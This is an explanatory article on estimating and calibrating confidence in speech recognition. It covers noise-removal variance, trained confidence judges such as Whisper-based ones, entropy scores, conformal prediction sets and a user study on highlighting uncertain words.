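Noise, a bad line and slurred speech should each lower a recogniser's confidence about as much as they lower its accuracy. Developers can work towards this by giving the recogniser a measure of how damaged the sound is, or by training a separate model to estimate whether its words are correct. They can also use recordings with known transcripts to work out how far to trust a given score.

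### Passing on the uncertainty of noise removal

Many systems remove noise before recognition, usually producing a single estimate of the clean speech, which the recogniser treats like a clean recording. If a slamming door covered the final "n" when a nurse said "fifteen", the cleaned recording may have no "n", which looks like strong evidence for "fifty".

The noise-removal stage can instead output a mean and a variance. In the classic method, the Wiener filter, these depend on the expected speech power S and noise power N in each short window and frequency band:

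mean = S / (S + N) × noisy signal

variance = S × N / (S + N)

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB, the variance is about 1% of the speech power. It rises to 50% at 0 dB and 91% at −10 dB, where the estimate contains little information about the speech.

Older recognisers could use this variance directly. They were built on hidden Markov models, which describe each piece of a speech sound by a bell curve over the measurements it usually produces. Maas, Huemmer and colleagues (2013), in *A Bayesian Network View on Acoustic Model-Based Techniques for Robust Speech Recognition*, derive the rule for combining the two. If the cleaned measurement equals the true one plus a bell-shaped error with a mean of zero, the variances add:

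p(cleaned measurement | sound) = Gaussian(mean of the sound, variance of the sound + variance of the noise removal)

Suppose a measurement of nasal energy averages 4 at the end of "fifteen" and 0 at the end of "fifty", with a variance of 1 for both. After noise removal, its value is 1. The probability of "fifty" is then:

| Variance of the noise removal | From the sound alone | If context favours "fifteen" by 3 to 1 |
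|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignored) | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

When the variance is high, the damaged sound does less to distinguish between candidate words, so context has more influence on the result. Frame precisions in speaker verification similarly reduce the weight of damaged frames.

The Wiener filter's variance applies to the raw spectrum, but recognisers work with measurements calculated from that spectrum. In their 2012 tutorial *Uncertainty Handling for Environment-Robust Speech Recognition*, Fernandez Astudillo, Deng and Vincent explain how to carry the variance through each step of the calculation. They calculate the mean and variance of the squared magnitudes, carry these through the sums within frequency bands, and assume that the logarithms of the sums roughly follow a bell curve. This takes about twice as much computation as calculating the ordinary measurements, plus the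 computation needed to estimate the noise.

The tutorial notes that the variance formula treats S and N as known exactly. In a related experiment in the tutorial, a more exact model of how speech and noise mix raised recognition accuracy from 95.90% to 98.27% when the software received the true noise, but only from 84.80% to 85.74% when it had to estimate the noise. A door slam is especially hard to estimate because it is so brief.

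Whisper does not model each sound with a bell curve, so the variance cannot be added to one. *An improved uncertainty decoding scheme with weighted samples for DNN-HMM hybrid systems* (2016) adapted the idea to recognisers that combined hidden Markov models with neural networks. According to the 2012 tutorial, noise removal and model adjustments add little once a recogniser has trained on a very large collection that includes noisy speech. This is probably why the approach is rare in today's recognisers.

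Neural noise removal has nevertheless produced better variance estimates. Fang, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Uncertainty into Neural Network-based Speech Enhancement*, trained a network to output both numbers, using a loss that included this term:

log(variance) + squared error / variance

A high variance reduces the penalty for a large error but increases the first term, so the loss is lowest when the variance equals the expected squared error. On new recordings, discarding the 20% of spectrogram points with the highest variance reduced the typical error by about two thirds. Adding the disagreement between several networks further improved the ranking of errors. *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Speech Enhancement Using Complex Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) combines several bell curves, which could represent two possibilities, such as an "n" that is either present or absent.

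These results show that a network can estimate where its cleaned sound is wrong, but not whether giving those estimates to a modern recogniser would improve its confidence scores.

### Training a model to judge the words

A confidence estimation module is a small network that learns to predict whether each word is right. Developers run the recogniser on transcribed speech, mark each output word as right or wrong, and train the module on these labels. Aggarwal and colleagues built a strong version for their February 2025 comparison. For each token, it received the probabilities of the leading candidates, the decoder's internal vector, the encoder's output and the alternative transcripts from beam search.

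Their own method used a copy of Whisper to estimate confidence. They replaced its last layer, which normally scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number between 0 and 1. The copy receives the recording and the finished transcript, and its output for the last token of each word is that word's confidence. They left the encoder unchanged and trained the decoder on about 1,700 hours of English from Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers.

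They tested a small and a large judge on transcripts from Whisper's large model, using Common Voice and eight collections that were not in the judges' training data. The table shows AUROC, the chance that a right word scores higher than a wrong one:

| Test set | WER | Softmax | Module | Small Whisper | Large Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 10.1% | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
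| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.6% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 5.3% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| VoxPopuli | 7.1% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 25.5% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Fleurs | 6.3% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| French audiobooks | 8.6% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Italian audiobooks | 17.7% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 7.9% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

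On Common Voice, the small judge and the module had similar normalised cross entropy (NCE), at 0.388 and 0.389, although the small judge has fewer than half as many parameters. The small judge beat the module on every new collection except Italian. The large judge was best on all nine sets, with an NCE of 0.541 on Common Voice. The module's AUROC was no better than the plain softmax's on five of the eight new collections, so what it had learned from Common Voice did not transfer well.

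Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the judges' advantage to Whisper's original training on 680,000 hours of varied speech. The comparison does not isolate the value of the audio, because the module also received the encoder's output. It is also weak evidence about calibration, since Aggarwal and colleagues recalibrated all the scores before computing NCE, and AUROC depends only on their order. The gain was largest on the noisy dinner-party conversations, but those also differ from Common Voice in speaking style.

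The large judge also worked on a commercial recogniser it had not been trained on, where it reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.86 for the recogniser's own confidence scores. But users have to run a second large network on every recording.

Jia and Van hamme instead used a module of about 600 parameters that receives no audio features. Its inputs are eight numbers from beam search: the token's score and rank, the total scores before and after it, and the four highest scores at that step. Trained and tested on audiobooks, the word-level version reduced the expected calibration error from 1.67% to 0.35% and the error in the worst bin from 17.91% to 8.17%. Much of the information needed for calibration is therefore already in the decoder's scores, at least for clean speech. The module also worked on noisy and conversational speech, but there both it and the recogniser had been trained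 on the same kind of recording, so the results do not show how well it would work with an unfamiliar microphone.

Selective temperature scaling, which Huo and colleagues used to correct Whisper's confident errors in noise, is also a trained correction and has the same limitation.

### Entropy scores that need no training

Laptev and Ginsburg looked for a score that would work on any recogniser without labelled data. Their recommended score uses Tsallis entropy, which gives small probabilities more weight than ordinary entropy does. With their preferred setting and a large vocabulary, it is approximately:

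score = exp(−1.5 × (sum of the cube roots of all the probabilities − 1))

| Probabilities | Softmax confidence | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.72 and 28 tokens with 0.01 each | 0.72 | 0.0001 |

The formula spreads out scores that the softmax puts close to 1, which makes a threshold easier to choose. But the scores are not probabilities. A token with a score of 0.73 may be right 99% of the time, so a voice agent would have to recalibrate the score before using it to calculate expected loss.

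Laptev and Ginsburg scored each word by its lowest token score. On harder audiobook recordings, the area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors rose from 32% with softmax probabilities to 47% with entropy scores for one type of recogniser. When they added noise, at signal-to-noise ratios from 30 dB down to 0 dB, the recognisers made more errors and entropy scores became better at finding them. They attribute this to the models' predictions being less certain than usual. Part of the improvement is probably automatic, because the area under this curve rises as errors become more common, even for random guessing.

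Errors were much harder to catch in pure noise, where the same recogniser invented about 0.4 words per second. With a threshold that rejected 5% of the correct words in real speech, softmax probabilities caught only 37% of the invented words, and the best entropy score 40%.

*An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* recommends temperature scaling followed by entropy, summed over each word's tokens, as a strong baseline. *Pisets* (2026) describes a transcription system for lectures and interviews that marks words as uncertain by applying a threshold to Whisper's token probabilities. The paper also notes that Whisper can write a spoken word in several ways, such as "cat", "Cat" or "C" followed by "at". Whisper divides the word's probability among these versions, so the score for one of them can be low even when the sound is clear.

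Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, tested entropy scores on impaired speech. They trained a language model to correct transcripts, either from the words alone or with a confidence score after each word. The word error rates (WERs) were:

| Speech | Uncorrected | Corrected without scores | Corrected with scores |
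|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease, shared sentences | 15.6% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Parkinson's disease, individual commands and spontaneous speech | 9.9% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| TORGO (mild to moderate dysarthria) | 10.8% | 20.0% | 10.6% |

Without scores, the language model sometimes changed words that were already right, in one case from "teased" to "asked". It nearly doubled the errors on TORGO. Adding the scores prevented most of these added errors but led to few additional corrections. The scores did not help on the shared sentences, perhaps because the model had seen them in training.

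Whisper's transcripts of TORGO had a WER of 8.6% without correction and between 8.5% and 15.4% with it, depending on the entropy formula's setting and the rule for combining scores. Hernandez and colleagues warn that entropy scores may not be well calibrated across different conditions.

### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes the standard procedure, which for single words would be:

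1. Collect n recordings with known words, similar to those the system will receive.
2. For each recording, subtract the probability of the correct word from 1. A high result means that the correct word looked unlikely.
3. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the limit.
4. For a new recording, keep every word for which 1 minus its probability is at or below the limit.

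With 99 recordings, the limit is the 90th result. If that result is 0.80, the set includes every word with a probability of at least 0.20. The candidates for the nurse's dose have probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the set contains "fifteen" and "fifty", and a voice agent could ask which of the two the nurse said.

The guarantee requires the old and new recordings to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new recording's result is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the recogniser is badly overconfident, although the sets may then need to be large.

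*Applying the conformal prediction paradigm for the uncertainty quantification* (Ernez, Arnold and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to transcripts. The researchers ran the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 on 2,620 clean audiobook recordings and built sets of sentences meant to include, with 80% confidence, at least one with a WER below 2%. The sets met this target 82% of the time and contained 29 sentences on average. A reader would not know which of the 29 to choose, so such sets are more useful to other software than to people.

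*CoVeR* (2025) points out that a set drawn from beam search can keep its guarantee only if the search reliably finds the right answer. In Ernez and colleagues' test, beam search kept about 312 candidates per recording, but the exact transcript was among them only 84% of the time, so a 90% guarantee of including it would have been impossible.

### Coverage in each condition

The guarantee is an average over all recordings, so it can fail badly in one group. Suppose 80% of a hospital's recordings are quiet and 20% are noisy, and the sets contain the right word in 95% of quiet recordings and 70% of noisy ones. The average is 90%, but the rate for a nurse who always works in a noisy ward is 70%. If half the recordings become noisy, the average falls to 82.5%, and the guarantee no longer applies because the new recordings are not exchangeable with the old ones.

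Ernez and colleagues found a gap of this kind between right and wrong words. Their classifier labelled each word correct, wrong or uncertain, where "uncertain" means the conformal set contains both labels. The set included the true label for 90% of words overall, but for 93% of the correct words and only 49% of the wrong ones. Since only about one word in twenty was wrong, the low coverage of wrong words hardly affected the average.

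The solution is to calculate separate limits for correct and wrong words. Coverage was then 90% for both groups, but the share of words marked uncertain rose from about 6% to 55%, so a person would have to check more than half the transcript. The researchers attribute the increase to the shortage of wrong words in their data.

Setting a separate limit for each group of acoustic conditions would also need a lot of data. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine recordings per group. With 100 per group, the true coverage would typically be about 3 percentage points above or below the target. Six microphones, five noise levels and ten speaker groups make 300 combinations, which would need 30,000 labelled recordings at 100 each. The system also has to identify the group correctly for every new recording. Ernez and colleagues tested only clean speech, so how well this works for noise or accents is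 unknown.

Stricter guarantees require even more data. Ernez and colleagues also wanted the promised error rate to hold for at least 90% of possible calibration sets, so they reduced the permitted error rate by the square root of ln(10) / (2n), where n is the number of calibration words. With 9,343 words, the reduction is 1.1 percentage points, which is too large to guarantee an error rate of 1%.

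*Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) applies conformal prediction to emotion recognition, where a set such as "angry or sad" may be more useful than a set of 29 sentences.

A voice agent often needs a different guarantee, that few of the words it accepts without asking the user are wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that ordinary acceptance thresholds do not generally ensure this, and describes methods that set the threshold using an upper confidence bound on the error rate. Suppose 500 calibration words score above a threshold and five of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.1%, so a developer who promised an error rate of at most 1% would need a stricter threshold or more data.

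### When to ask again

If a repetition always gives the right word, an agent should accept a word when:

confidence ≥ 1 − cost of asking / cost of an error

If a wrong dose is 200 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever its confidence in the dose is below 0.995. It should never ask about "please" if getting that word wrong is less bad than asking. A single confidence threshold for the whole transcript is therefore a poor choice.

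Asking a speaker to repeat a word can fail too, and how often it does depends on the cause of the uncertainty. Suppose "fifteen" has a calibrated confidence of 0.72, so the chance of error is 0.28. On a common scale of harm and effort, an error counts as 20, asking for a repetition as 1, and having a pharmacist confirm the dose, which always finds the error, as 3. If a door slam caused the uncertainty, a repetition reduces the chance of error to 0.02. If the recogniser handles the nurse's accent poorly, a repetition reduces it only to 0.25.

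| Action | Expected cost, door slam | Expected cost, unfamiliar accent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Ask the nurse to repeat | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Ask the pharmacist | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The confidence score is the same in both cases, but the best action differs. An overconfident score would lead to a worse choice in both. With a score of 0.97, the expected loss from accepting the word would appear to be only 0.6, so the agent would accept it, although the true expected loss is 5.6.

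### Do scores help people find errors?

In a 2025 user study by Kuhn and colleagues, highlighting doubtful words hardly changed how many errors people removed. Each participant corrected German Whisper transcripts in three versions of an editor. One had no highlighting, one underlined about 4% of the words, and one used a confidence threshold of 0.99 and underlined 13 to 21%. Participants removed 45% of the errors with the most underlining and 47% with none, and the differences between the three versions were not statistically significant.

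The underlining did affect where people made changes. When few words were underlined, the odds that a participant changed a word were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined, but when many were underlined there was no clear effect. Since about half the flagged words were correct even at the best thresholds, some of this attention went to words that needed no correction. Of the 16 people who commented on the underlining, ten found it irritating and seven said they had started to ignore it.

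The study tested the recogniser's ordinary scores on fairly good recordings, and participants could not replay the audio. Better scores, such as those from a Whisper judge, might help more, but they could not mark words the recogniser left out either.

The same scores were more informative about whole transcripts than about individual words. Across the nine recognisers that Kuhn and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between a transcript's average confidence and its WER ranged from −0.42 to −0.88, where −1 would be perfect. Editors with limited time may therefore benefit more from using the scores to choose which recordings to check in full than to find individual words to check.
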